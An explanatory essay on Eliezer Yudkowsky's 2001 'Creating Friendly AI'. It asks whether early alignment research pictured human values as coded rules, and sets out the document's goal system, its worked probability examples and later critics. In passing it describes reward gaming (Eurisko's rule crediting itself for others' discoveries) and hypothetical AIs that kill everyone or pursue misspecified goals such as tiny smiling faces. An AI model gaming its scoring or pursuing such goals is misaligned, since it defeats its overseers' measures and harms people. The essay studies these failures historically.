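# Creating Friendly AI (2001) and whether early alignment work pictured values as coded rules

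## The 2001 document and the dispute it bears on

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), is a nearly book-length design document on how to build an artificial intelligence that benefits people and keeps benefiting them however capable it becomes. Yudkowsky wrote it at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit he had founded the year before, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He was 21 and had not attended high school or college. The document is one of the first long technical treatments of how to get an AI system to pursue what people want from it, a problem researchers now call AI alignment. Because it is so early, it is useful evidence in a later dispute about how the field's first writers thought human values would get into a machine.

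Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. The term covers every system that can make plans in the real world and act on them, including systems far beyond human ability. He therefore ruled out any safety measure that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a measure might work well for a while but would fail in the long run.

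### From side project to version 1.0

In September 2000 Yudkowsky set aside a longer paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, to write what he expected to be a short companion piece. The phrase "friendly AI" was in use by that autumn. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) replied to a message that mentioned his talk on the subject at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in the audience.

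*Creating Friendly AI* began as part of a longer paper. Yudkowsky put the unfinished part online in January 2001, at 187 kilobytes. By April it had reached about 740 kilobytes, against 360 for the rest of the paper. Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, announced it on 18 April as an "open commentary" draft for academics and futurists, ahead of its official launch. In May he split the longer paper in two, with one part on general intelligence and the other on Friendliness. Version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* followed on 15 June 2001, at 909 kilobytes, together with a set of guidelines for AI projects. The edition that the institute later typeset has 278 numbered pages, about sixty of which contain frequently asked questions and a glossary.

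Nobody had implemented any of the design. The institute had one full-time worker and no code, and in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote somewhat heatedly that it was begging for the money to start programming. The document is therefore good evidence of what its author pictured, but not that the design would have worked. Computer scientists made the same point at the time. When McCullagh (2001) covered the draft for *Wired* in *Making HAL Your Pal*, a well-known researcher, whom he did not name, told him to call back when there was running code. Alon Halevy of the University of Washington thought that making a reasonably intelligent machine would be so hard that making it friendly would be easy by comparison.

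Yudkowsky meant other people to use the design. He told McCullagh that it was close to the level of code and that any fairly advanced AI project could readily implement it. Ben Goertzel, chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, had already asked how to make his own system Friendly. In *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, Yudkowsky (2001) recalled sending him a paper with diagrams within about a week, and said that Webmind went out of business soon afterwards. Yudkowsky also expected someone to improve on the work. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a hypothetical later researcher who writes *Creating Friendlier AI*, with a better design and a quite different philosophy behind it, and states that a truly perfect Friendly AI should be able to redesign itself along those lines.

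A year after *Creating Friendly AI* was published, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in a mailing-list reply, *Re: QUES: CFAI*, that there often seemed to be some confusion about which question the document was meant to answer. Science-fiction writers and journalists often ask how people can know that their AIs will not turn on them. He thought the document happened to offer some answers to that, but he had set out to answer how to make sure that it does not matter who the programmers are. He wanted a strategy of limited complexity that would lead to the same good AI whoever built and taught it. His reason was partly moral. A handful of programmers would be standing in for all of humanity, and if the AI's morals ended up reflecting theirs in particular, he thought they would be stealing something that belonged to everyone. He gave this explanation after the fact, but the 2001 text already has the same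 idea in its answers to common questions.

### The machine he had in mind

A seed AI is an AI built to rewrite and improve its own code. Each improvement can make it better at finding the next, so its ability may increase very quickly. Yudkowsky's default case was a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and gains, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world.

He defended this choice of scenario with an analogy from bridge building. Someone forecasting the revenue of a toll bridge is being conservative if she assumes that half the expected traffic will turn up. The engineer of the same bridge is being conservative if he assumes ten times the traffic, most of it in fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted the engineer's kind of caution, and he listed the assumptions that it implied. The most important for the present purpose are these:

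| Matter | The easier assumption | The assumption Yudkowsky wanted designers to make |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of self-improvement | Months or years to pass the human level, with human help | Weeks or hours to superintelligence, with no human input |
| What Friendliness must survive | Minor changes in the AI's intelligence and outlook | Drastic changes in both |
| Balance of power | The AI has to cooperate with humans to survive | The AI has its own advanced nanotechnology and need not bargain |
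| Access to its own goals | The AI lacks the skill to rewrite its goal system | The AI understands its goal system and can change any part of it |
| Room for failure | Someone can always pull the plug on the first version | The first version must reach superhuman ability with no error it cannot recover from |
| The programmers | They have understood the problem completely | They make fundamental philosophical errors |

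Part of the argument is that an AI running a city's traffic puts a few million lives at stake, while one with advanced nanotechnology puts billions at stake. Multiplying lives by probability, a 0.1% chance of the larger case matters as much as certainty of the smaller one. Yudkowsky said that he was not a strict utilitarian in this sense, but he thought the calculation made a valid point about which cases to prepare for. He reasoned partly from caution and partly from his belief that a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction from the institute, states the institute's belief that true AI was possible within ten years and concedes that this was not a conservative view.

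Yudkowsky assumed that there would be no second chance, and he called programmer error "nearly certain". He therefore ruled out only the errors that the AI could not recover from, and concluded that the AI itself must be able to find and repair the mistakes its makers had put into it. But if the system that takes off is stupid enough, he wrote, he was not sure that any amount of programming or training could give it a structure that would last.

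Creating Friendly AI assumes that the AI can change any part of itself, including its goals. A value that programmers write into the source code will therefore last only if the AI sees a reason to keep it, so Yudkowsky told designers to think in terms of features that the AI would rebuild if someone deleted them. Even where he has programmers write something down, his plan could not consist only of coding values in.

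*Creating Friendly AI* distinguishes two kinds of goals. A supergoal is a goal that the AI values for its own sake and from which all its other goals get their value. A subgoal is a goal that the AI values only because it predicts that reaching it will lead to a supergoal, as a commuter values getting into the car because it leads to getting to work. Yudkowsky's AI has a single supergoal, Friendliness, and learns what that involves partly from statements that its programmers type in.

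### What "explicitly coded" can mean

Critics of the field say that early alignment writers pictured programmers coding human values explicitly. The claim matters because people use it to argue that language models, which learn a good deal about human values from ordinary text, have removed the old worry. *Alignment is proven tractable*, a LessWrong post, traces much of the thinking from before about 2022 to the premise that nobody could convey their values to a computer. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) concludes that people at MIRI should probably consider alignment easier than they once did.

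Much depends on what the critic means by "explicitly coded", and there are at least three possibilities.

The crudest way to picture values as code is as a list of rules or prohibitions. The standard example is Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being and oblige it to obey orders. McCullagh brought them up in his article on the draft, and also described friendliness as "built into the AI as surely as our genes are coded into us". Yudkowsky wrote to him the same day to complain that the article had left out the actual proposal, and offered a sentence that would have helped, "Friendliness is not imposed, it's what the AI *wants* to do". *Creating Friendly AI* clearly rejects rule lists. In it, Yudkowsky denies that the field consists of drawing up endless prohibitions, and complains that too much of the debate consists of painstakingly phrased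 wishes with a subclause for every special case. He holds that a Friendly AI, like any intelligent system, has to manage without explicit instructions for each situation. If the claim about early alignment work is only that it pictured values as lists of rules, this document is a counterexample.

A critic may instead mean a goal, or a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes by how good they are), that programmers write themselves. Either can be very short. *What is Friendly AI?* gives the example of an AI in a car factory whose supergoal is to paint cars green. That AI has no list of prohibitions, but its programmers have specified by hand everything it values. Quoting Yudkowsky's objections to rule lists doesn't answer this critic, because someone can reject rule lists and still expect a programmer to write the goal.

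In a weaker sense of coding values, people design the architecture by hand and the AI learns the values. In the car factory, the programmers would build an AI that treats its current goal as uncertain and accepts correction about it, and the same design would work for any colour the factory later wanted. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work, describes the 2001 document roughly this way, as a work about the architecture of goal systems rather than the content of the goals. Whether such a design counts as coding values is partly a question of definition. Engineers also choose a language model's network and training procedure, and few people would say that they had thereby coded its values. In this weaker sense, the charge is a serious one only if the part built by hand must itself contain much of the moral content, and readers can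 check the text to see how much it contains.

*Creating Friendly AI* can be read in three ways. It may support the charge that early alignment work pictured values as coded rules, because it shows an early and influential writer planning a goal system that programmers would design and whose supergoal they would choose. It may refute the charge, because the programmers in it are teachers, and the AI learns values from them and corrects what they got wrong. Or it may show little either way, because Yudkowsky dropped the design, and as early as 2004 his *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* updated the part of the theory that describes what Friendliness is.

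## The case that values were to be coded: one supergoal and a designed goal system

A critic can drop the claim that early alignment work pictured values as lists of rules and still argue that it pictured them as coded. In this more careful version, the AI would learn how to get what it wanted, but programmers would choose what it wanted and design the system that derived every other motive from that choice. The goal system Yudkowsky designed in *Creating Friendly AI* is good evidence for this view, and he included enough numbers for a reader to check how it works.

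### How desirability flows backward

The design starts from a simple picture of choice. A mind has one image of the world as it is and another of the world as it wants it to be, and it picks the action it predicts will lead from the first to the second. Its behaviour depends on its beliefs as much as on its wants. In Yudkowsky's example, a mind that wants a wet sponge puts the sponge in water if it believes that water makes sponges wet, and sets it on fire if it believes that fire does. Once it learns that fire doesn't make sponges wet, it may change its method, but it still wants a wet sponge.

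Desirability is a number expressing how far the AI expects an event to serve its supergoals. In what Yudkowsky calls a causal goal system, if A is desirable and the AI predicts that B leads to A, then B takes on some of A's desirability. B keeps it only as long as A stays desirable and the prediction holds.

In his worked example, the AI has to decide whether to bring about A, which would in turn help it reach a further goal, B. From what it expects to follow, the AI gives A a desirability of 23.75. Leaving A undone has some good consequences too, worth 8.94. The AI therefore chooses A, and the advantage of having A over not having it is 23.75 − 8.94 = 14.81. Any step towards A draws its value from this difference. Suppose that some further event, E, would bring about A 83% of the time. E is then worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. Now suppose that something changes the desirability of B to 10:

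| Quantity | At first | After B changes to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Desirability of A | 23.75 | 19 |
| Desirability of not-A | 8.94 | 8.94 |
| Advantage of A over not-A | 14.81 | 10.06 |
| Desirability of E (83% chance of leading to A) | 12.29 | 8.35 |

E has lost about a third of its value because of a change two steps further along the chain. Yudkowsky did not think a mind needs such exact figures. People manage with rough feelings about how likely or desirable something is, and he thought that tracking desirability to nineteen decimal places would add nothing useful to a program's intelligence.

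Most cases of C may lead to B, and most cases of B to A, while no case of C ever leads to A. A well-designed AI would then give C none of A's desirability, because desirability in this system means only that something leads to a supergoal, a property Yudkowsky calls "leads-to-supergoal-ness".

On this account subgoals are mostly a way of saving effort. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, judged positions partly by counting pieces, although pieces are worth nothing in chess except as a means to winning. It had to, because even a billion moves a second is far too few to follow every position to the end of the game. With enough computing power, an AI could do without subgoals altogether and judge each action by how well it expected the action to fulfil the supergoal. Yudkowsky describes this ideal in words that translate easily into a formula. For an AI with a single supergoal, it comes to

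desirability of an action = sum over possible worlds *w* of P(*w*, given the action) × F(*w*)

where P is the probability that the action results in world *w*, and F measures how far that world fulfils the supergoal. (His version allows several supergoals, each with its own weight. With only one, the weight is the same for every action and does not affect the ranking.)

P contains everything the AI learns about how the world works, and F contains everything it values. The charge is about F, which someone has to supply, since nothing in the machinery described so far does.

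### Friendliness at the top

Friendliness is the AI's only supergoal, but Yudkowsky says it does not overrule the AI's other goals. Overruling would imply that those goals were desirable on their own and could compete with Friendliness. In his system, the AI sees another goal as desirable only if it leads to Friendliness.

He calls such a system "cleanly Friendly". In ordinary AI work, he thinks, engineers can use whatever works because nothing distorts their judgement. With Friendliness, he expects people to rationalise the messy parts of their own motives, even the ugly ones, so he wants a strong prejudice in favour of the tidy design. He also argues that if every subgoal is only a belief about what leads to what, a bad subgoal is a factual error that the AI can correct like any other. Practical limits may force designers to accept some mess, but he expects the resulting mistakes to be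 temporary as long as the AI itself regards the clean version as the standard.

Self-improvement tests this design because the programmers of a young AI may well want it to spend most of its time becoming more capable, and comparatively little being kind to the few people within reach. Yudkowsky calls it an incorrect "hack" to make self-improvement a second supergoal with a greater value than Friendliness. He tells the programmers to ask themselves why they want the AI to improve. Their reason is that a more powerful Friendly AI would do people more good later, and he says they should put that reasoning into the AI. Self-improvement leads to a more effective future AI, which leads to more Friendliness, so both are desirable because of the Friendliness they lead to.

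In Yudkowsky's design, the AI puts most of its present effort into self-improvement, or into work for users if it is a commercial system, because the prospect of future Friendliness carries the most value. It also gives some weight to being Friendly now, which gives it direct experience of what Friendliness involves. From day to day, it might behave much like the AI with the shortcut, which values self-improvement for its own sake. But if self-improvement stopped helping people, that AI would have no reason to stop, while Yudkowsky's would lose its motive once it no longer predicted that improving itself would help.

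From this case he draws the general rule that there is never a valid reason to turn one of the programmers' subgoals into a supergoal of the AI. The AI should derive its goals the same way the programmers derive theirs. If that seems impossible, either the AI lacks a necessary part of goal reasoning or the programmers have not fully documented their motives.

That last clause is close to the strongest support a critic could want, because it has programmers examine their own goals, write them down in full and reproduce the structure in a machine. But the rule also forbids programmers from simply writing in a desired behaviour as an end. They have to give the AI the reasons for it. Friendliness is the only one of their aims that needs no further reason, so the charge that values were to be coded has to rest on Friendliness alone.

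### The AI that tried to make thunder

Yudkowsky's fullest example of learning shows the division between ends and means most clearly. A simple AI has the goal of making a loud noise. It is in a room with a microphone, a camera and a computer monitor that it controls. It can reason, but it perceives only the overall levels of red, green and blue light and the overall volume of sound.

One night, after the programmers have gone home, a thunderstorm begins. The AI notices that a spike in light often precedes a swell in sound by one to thirty seconds. These spikes have a characteristic colour, and the brighter ones are followed sooner by louder noise. This strongly suggests that the flashes cause the noise. The AI already knows that its monitor can brighten the room a little, so it considers flashing the monitor to make thunder.

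The AI is 80% confident that flashes cause noise. If they do, a flash should produce a noise 95% of the time, so the chance of success is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. A loud noise is worth 100, so flashing the monitor is worth 76. Yudkowsky sets the cost of a flash at 1 and adds a 1% chance that real lightning strikes at the right moment. That raises the value of flashing to 76.19 and gives doing nothing a value of 0.95. The net advantage of flashing is 76.19 − 1 − 0.95 = 74.24, so the AI flashes the monitor.

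The AI flashes its monitor, but no noise follows. Its hypothesis was wrong, since the light and sound of a storm have a common cause. Yudkowsky asks whether the AI needs a built-in equivalent of pain or frustration to stop it from flashing forever, and answers that ordinary probability is enough. Out of 100 possible worlds in which the AI has just flashed its monitor, the hypothesis is true in 80. A noise follows in 76 of those, and happens not to follow in the other 4. In the remaining 20 worlds, the hypothesis is false and there is no noise. Silence therefore leaves 24 worlds, and the hypothesis is true in only 4 of them, so the AI's confidence drops from 80% to about 17%.

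Another try is still worthwhile, with a net advantage of 14.99. After a second silence, confidence falls to about 1% and the advantage to −0.06, so the AI gives up. Yudkowsky calls this process Bayesian reinforcement, after Bayes' theorem, which describes how evidence should change beliefs. He thought the scheme would stay consistent when an AI planned several attempts ahead, but he didn't take the trouble to prove it and offered to print the name of anyone who did.

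The noise is worth 100 throughout. The AI has learned that flashing does not work, but nothing that happened in the room could have taught it that noise was not worth having. In a footnote, Yudkowsky writes, "We won't ask why this is desirable," and adds that perhaps some programmer set it as an intellectual challenge.

This example supports only a limited conclusion. It is about how a primitive system might do without pleasure and pain, and the loud noise stands in for any goal rather than serving as a model of Friendliness. But it does establish that this kind of learning acts on predictions, so an AI with a bad supergoal would need something else to correct it. Yudkowsky knew this, and when he introduces the two kinds of goal, he warns that the flexibility of subgoals does not automatically extend to supergoals and that extending it may take a deliberate design effort. He makes that effort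 elsewhere in the document, with a supergoal that the AI can doubt.

Bayesian reinforcement can also produce motives that look like ends from the outside. A common worry was that a Friendly AI would be too "utilitarian" for curiosity and would drop it after a few fruitless attempts. Yudkowsky's remedy is for the programmers to tell the AI that curiosity very rarely succeeds but is enormously valuable when it does. Suppose it succeeds once in a thousand tries, and the AI starts out 98% confident of this. After 416 failures, its confidence is still 97%. It takes 1,694 failures to fall to 90%, and 8,483 to fall to 1%. Such an AI would be as stubbornly curious as a person without needing a second supergoal.

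Yudkowsky contrasted this causal goal system with an associative one, in which desirability spreads to whatever resembles or accompanies a desirable thing. In the thunderstorm example, an associative system would come to value flashes and keep flashing its monitor even though no noise followed. As a challenge to readers, he claimed that a clean causal system could do anything an associative one could and would never be more than 1% slower. He had built neither, so this was a prediction, but it shows that he favored value that stays where the designers put it over value that spreads with experience.

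### Boxes, tokens and classical AI

Yudkowsky expected his diagrams to remind readers of classical AI, the older approach in which programs reason with symbols and rules that a person can read. "Don't worry about the classical-AI look," he writes above the first diagram. He explains that he uses neat boxes so that everything fits on one graph. A box labelled "Goal B" need not be a data structure, since the goal may be a complex of memories and abstracted experiences. He says the graph relates to the AI's thoughts as a flowchart does to a programmer's mind.

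Yudkowsky repeats the warning about a later diagram, which includes a box for fulfilling users' requests. He says the box does not have to be a "suggestively named LISP token". Lisp was the favourite programming language of classical AI, and the worry is that a programmer types in a symbol called HAPPINESS and then assumes the program knows something about happiness. He was blunter in a 2001 mailing-list reply, *Contextualizing seed-AI proposals*, where he wrote that classical AI could sort of represent how concepts fit together but never had any actual concepts, only tokens standing in for them.

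Critics sometimes quote another of Yudkowsky's remarks from the period, that he was instinctively suspicious of anyone who proposed to solve a problem with a neural net. The remark is fair evidence that he did not foresee how AI would develop, but it doesn't show that he favored classical AI. *Creating Friendly AI* relies on his companion work on general intelligence, and he tells readers that the ideas in that work are not classical AI, neural networks or agent-based AI. He recommends background reading to anyone who knows those fields better than cognitive science in general.

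The disclaimers are convincing about how the AI stores its goals but less so about how the goals fit together, and the best evidence for this comes from Yudkowsky himself. He describes the typical goal system of classical AI's golden age as a supergoal with a hierarchy of subgoals beneath it, and cites SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for moving blocks around a simulated table. He then lists "obvious extensions" that would still be classical AI, including numerical desirabilities, subgoals that serve more than one parent, and subgoals that only probably work. The example with A, B and E is built largely from these. Yudkowsky adds that any working mind would need to be considerably more complicated, for example by replanning when it gets new information or by following rules of thumb. But he thinks the AI should probably still treat the simple formula as the standard that its more complicated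 workings approximate.

The disclaimers also don't cover where F comes from. The programmers can choose a goal made of memories and experiences just as they can choose one stored in a single symbol.

### What the critics were criticising

Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College, gave one of the fullest versions of the claim that the field assumed logic-style AI. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) attacks stories in which an AI told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip or fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. He argues that people find these stories credible only because they assume a design he calls Canonical Logical AI. Its knowledge consists of separate symbols, which logic combines into statements with degrees of truth. Its motives are statements of the same kind, which the system breaks down into subgoals, and it ranks outcomes with a utility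 function. Each symbol at the system's core must have a more or less transparent meaning, so the meaning of one thing can't be spread over a cluster of symbols.

Loosemore describes a further assumption, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Under it, an AI that has reached a conclusion cannot consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong, even when its builders tell it so. He thinks this is incoherent, since any superintelligence would know that its reasoning was fallible. He prefers designs in which many small elements adjust to one another under many weak constraints, so that no single statement contains the system's values. By his count, about seven billion intelligences of that kind existed, all of them people, and none of the logical kind did.

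Loosemore does not cite *Creating Friendly AI*, and the works by Yudkowsky in his reference list date from 2008 and 2011, so his paper is at most indirect evidence about the 2001 design. Both his description and that design include a supergoal, subgoals beneath it and ranking by expected value. But the 2001 design does not require transparent symbols, if Yudkowsky's notes on his diagrams are taken literally. The infallible AI Loosemore describes is also nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted, since Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would make errors and wanted an AI that could find them.

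The smiling faces are an awkward example for Loosemore because, in the passage he quotes, the AI gets its idea of happiness from a neural network trained on pictures of faces, not from a written definition. The argument is also older than the 2006 starting date he gives it. Bill Hibbard, a researcher, had proposed that AIs learn to value human happiness as it shows in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected to this learned value in May 2003, arguing that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy such an AI just as well. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that any truly intelligent mind would develop a richer model of what makes people happy.

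In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, a 2018 book chapter, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and two co-authors do cite the 2001 document, and they come closer than the other critics to making the charge against it. To keep an AI's motives from drifting, a designer can hardwire its goals and make it work through the full chain of predictions each time it acts. They call this "essentially the first and most common proposition" in the literature on the safety of general AI, citing *Creating Friendly AI* and a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They think it leaves designers with a nearly impossible job. An AI that keeps learning will keep changing its understanding of the words in its goal, so the designers would have to specify the goal completely by hand.

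Herd and colleagues suggest that people avoid some of this trouble because human values spread by association. A Christian who loses his faith often keeps helping the poor because he has come to value it for its own sake. In Yudkowsky's clean system, a subgoal loses its value as soon as its justification fails. He counted this as an advantage, and it probably is one when the justification was false and the supergoal is sound. If the supergoal itself has gone wrong, Herd and colleagues have the stronger argument.

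Their account of the chain of predictions is accurate. "Hardwired" is harder to defend, because Yudkowsky expected an AI that could rewrite any part of itself and wanted it to be able to correct its supergoal. The authors partly concede this a page later, when they cite the same document among partial solutions to the problem, such as giving the AI a strong goal of double-checking how it interprets its instructions. They doubt that this is enough, since an AI could also misread the instruction to double-check.

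In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014), Mark Waser of the Digital Wisdom Institute also objects to relying on a clean causal hierarchy with Friendliness as its only top-level goal. He thinks it would work only in a world without outside interference, where the top goal could not contradict itself and nobody could replace it accidentally or maliciously. But Waser wanted to fix more in advance than Yudkowsky did, and by that measure the charge of wanting to code values fits him better. He argues for unbreakable rules and for moral emotions that the AI cannot modify. He points to Eurisko, a program of the early 1980s in which one rule earned a nearly perfect score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Eurisko's programmer had to put a small part of the code out of the program's reach.

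Ben Goertzel, formerly of Webmind, read *Creating Friendly AI* closely soon after it came out. In an essay on the morality of AI, Goertzel (2002) dismisses programming moral rules into an AI as the most simplistic approach. He reports that Yudkowsky considers Friendliness too subtle to program in as a set of rules and thinks people must teach it to the AI through interaction. Goertzel objects instead to the structure of Yudkowsky's goal hierarchy. In minds as he understands them, the most abstract values are at the top and the concrete ones derive from them, whereas Yudkowsky puts something quite concrete, being good to humans, above everything else. Goertzel expects an AI that rewrites itself to overturn this arrangement before long, but he admits that nobody can calculate the odds and that his intuition differs from Yudkowsky's.

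In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), the Singularity Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, debated AI safety with Pei Wang of Temple University. Wang argued that a friendly AI would come mainly from "proper education, not proper design", because any adaptive system's goals change with experience, whatever goals it starts with. He named Yudkowsky's approach but did not cite the 2001 document. Muehlhauser replied that he could not tell whether they disagreed, since the most promising approach he knew of was an AI that learned human values.

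Hibbard's other complaint about the document is hard to reconcile with the charge that values were to be coded. In his May 2003 *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, he searched the institute's recommendations and the matching parts of *Creating Friendly AI* for rigorous definitions of words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", and found none. The programmers or the AI itself would decide the meanings, and only a superintelligence could work out the full definition of Friendliness. This worried him because he expected rich companies and governments to build the most powerful AIs, and loose terms would let them fill in whatever values suited them. If he read the document correctly, F had been named but barely defined in 2001, and much of its content would depend on what the programmers told the AI once it was running.

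## The case that values were to be taught: programmers' statements as evidence

In *Creating Friendly AI*, the AI learns most of what it knows about Friendliness from sentences that programmers type, and it weighs each sentence as evidence. The case that Yudkowsky meant values to be taught rests mainly on this part of the design.

In July 2001, the researcher Anders Sandberg mentioned "pre-programmed friendliness" on a mailing list, alongside encryption and locks. Yudkowsky replied that he wished people would stop using "pre-programmed", or even "programmed", in connection with Friendliness. Sandberg asked what else to call it when someone deliberately sets friendliness as the AI's supergoal upon creation. Yudkowsky answered that the AI should absorb the thinking people use to develop and correct their goals, and not only one person's goals at one moment. He said that even "designed-in" would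 misrepresent the idea. But Sandberg had a point, because programmers do put Friendliness at the top of the goal system. The disagreement is about how much of Friendliness's content they specify when they do so.

### Deciding, learning and wanting to learn

Yudkowsky divides the problem of building a Friendly AI into content, acquisition and structure. Content is getting the AI to decide a particular question correctly, such as whether a doctor is wrong to give a lethal injection to a dying patient who has asked for it. Acquisition is building an AI that can learn Friendliness, and structure is building one that wants to learn it.

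He thought acquisition was probably harder than structure in absolute terms. But an AI that cannot learn complicated things is not intelligent enough to need Friendliness, so whoever builds a dangerous AI will already have solved the general problem of learning. That would not solve structure, because an AI might be able to work out what people mean by kindness and have no reason to do so. He therefore considered structure the one problem specific to Friendly AI. *What is Friendly AI?* makes the same distinction between the ability and the desire to learn.

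Yudkowsky largely assumed that a machine could grasp human values, which removed one reason to spell them out in code. He imagines a sceptic who attacks a one-paragraph definition of Friendliness with the story of an AI that sets out to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem, and turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. He points out that the objection works only because everyone in the audience knows that this would be unfriendly. People have some internal machinery for making such judgements. If an AI could fully understand that machinery, designers might not have to compromise at all.

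He rejected lists of prohibitions and also played down the final content of moral decisions, which he called the icing on the cake. He wrote that theorising about content was great fun but worse than useless without a theory of acquisition and structure. He also expected the architecture to be far smaller than the content, just as human genes carry limited information for wiring up the hippocampus, which then encodes a lifetime of memories. *What is Friendly AI?* puts the human genome at 750 megabytes and describes the data in an adult brain as too much for anyone to program deliberately. On this analogy, programmers would write something like the genome, and the AI would learn the rest.

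Yudkowsky thought that, with an excellent architecture, programmers might in theory be able to teach an AI Friendliness without a formal theory of its content. They could simply answer the AI's questions about hypothetical scenarios and real decisions, and the AI would generalise from the answers, asking for their reasons as it went. Even someone answering on gut instinct might produce the same AI as an expert. He stressed the "might", because he saw several obvious ways for this to go wrong unless the AI started out with strong ideas about what to absorb. He also said that it would never happen in practice, because nobody could develop such an architecture without having specific ideas about content.

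### What a typed sentence does

Suppose a programmer types "the sky is blue". *What is Friendly AI?* describes a simple tool that would store this as a bare fact, with no record of where it came from, so the programmers would have to edit the memory directly to change it. A more advanced AI would perceive the keystrokes much as it perceives anything else and estimate how likely the programmer is to know the colour of the sky. It would then assign a probability to the claim that the sky is blue, and it could later check the claim with a camera. If the programmer typed the next day that the sky is purple at night, the AI would change its mind, because it had believed the sky was blue only on the programmer's word.

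Yudkowsky calls such a statement a programmer affirmation. He introduces it as a way of teaching means rather than ends. When the programmers can see that one thing leads to another and the AI can't, they tell it so. The AI should use Bayes' theorem to decide how far to believe them, and Yudkowsky introduces the theorem with the example of a medical test. One person in a hundred has a certain cancer. The test misses 2% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. Out of 10,000 people, 98 with cancer and 990 without it test positive, so a positive result means only about a 9% chance of cancer, though most people assume it means 90%.

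He then applies the theorem to the affirmation "curiosity leads to discoveries". The AI starts out doubtful and gives this only a 10% chance. It also has expectations about what the programmer will say if curiosity does lead to discoveries, and what the programmer will say if it doesn't. Spread over 100,000 possible worlds, these expectations look like this:

| | Programmer says it does | Programmer says it doesn't | Programmer says nothing |
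|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds where curiosity leads to discoveries (10,000) | 9,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Worlds where it doesn't (90,000) | 9 | 72,000 | 17,991 |
| AI's belief afterwards that it does | 99.90% | 0.14% | 4.76% |

When the AI reads "curiosity leads to discoveries", it can only be in one of the 9,009 worlds in the first column of numbers. Curiosity works in 9,000 of them, so the AI's confidence that it works rises from 10% to 99.90%. If the programmer says the opposite, the AI's confidence that curiosity does not work rises from 90% to 99.86%. The AI expects programmers to remark on useful habits more often than on useless ones, so if the programmer says nothing, its confidence that curiosity does not work still rises from 90% to 95.24%. Yudkowsky had not intended this last effect. He also admitted to making up the numbers, although he chose their proportions deliberately.

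The AI's confidence depends most on the 9 in the table, which reflects how rarely it expects the programmer to recommend curiosity when curiosity is useless, only once in 10,000 cases. Changing the other figures makes much less difference. If the programmers are lazy and speak up half as often when curiosity does work, the 9,000 becomes 4,500, and the AI still ends up 99.80% confident. But if they wrongly recommend curiosity once in a hundred cases, the 9 becomes 900 and the AI's confidence reaches only 90.9%. At one case in ten, it reaches only 50%.

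### From curiosity to Friendliness

The same arithmetic applies to the statement "X is Friendly", where X could be any action or outcome. This time the AI begins 90% confident that X is Friendly. If the programmer agrees, its confidence rises to 99.86%. If the programmer types "X is unFriendly", the AI's belief that X is unFriendly goes from 10% to 99.90%. Silence, which Yudkowsky describes as a very slight indicator of consent, raises the AI's confidence that X is Friendly to 95.24%.

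These figures also make an objection stronger evidence than an approval. The AI expects programmers to mistakenly approve of something unFriendly once in 100 cases, but to mistakenly object to something Friendly only once in 10,000. That bias seems sensible for a young AI, though Yudkowsky does not point it out.

The AI would learn what its supergoal is from statements like these, which would fill in F, the measure of supergoal fulfilment in the formula for desirability. In this part of the design, the programmers supply the name "Friendliness" and then a stream of evidence about what it refers to. The AI believes that the programmers know something about Friendliness that it does not, and that what they type reflects this knowledge. For this to work, the AI must also regard its current idea of Friendliness as a fallible description of something outside itself. Yudkowsky calls this external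 reference semantics.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI sold as a data-mining tool. It values efficiency because efficiency helps it fulfil users' requests, and it is 98% confident that fulfilling requests leads to Friendliness. Satisfied customers press a "happy user" button, while the programmers type messages such as "You have not been Friendly". When a customer is happy and the programmers object, the AI has found a case where pleasing the user was wrong. After enough such cases, it can form a new concept that covers the failures but not the successes. Yudkowsky suggests that it might try out the rule that fulfilling a request from Saddam Hussein leads to unFriendliness. The AI would have come up with this rule itself, from the programmers' judgments of particular cases.

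Yudkowsky expected to pass on his own moral views in the same way. His working account of Friendliness was what he called volition-based Friendliness, which means respecting what sentient beings want for themselves and helping them get it. When someone asked in June 2002 what this would and would not allow, he suggested asking him specific questions and looking for the pattern in his answers, since an AI would learn it that way. At first the AI would borrow the programmers' decisions about particular cases and ask them about any gaps. The programmers still had to answer as well as they could. Telling the AI to let a superintelligence work everything out would not help, because the AI needed to see how people reach a concrete moral conclusion.

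### Growing out of the programmers' word

A programmer affirmation can begin as little more than a promise that something will eventually lead to Friendliness, along with a statement that the AI is too young to understand why. The concepts in it may have very little content. Yudkowsky called this stage "skeleton Friendliness" and expected the AI to fill in the content through experience.

For instance, the programmers might tell the AI to avoid "obscuration", meaning anything that makes it harder for them to see what it is doing. The AI's idea of this would be sketchy at first. Each time the programmers point out an instance, the AI stores it as an example. If its existing idea doesn't cover the example, it has to find a broader one. If it had already partly recognised the example, the programmers' confirmation makes it more certain. It can also look for ambiguous cases and ask about them,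 which is quicker than waiting for a mistake.

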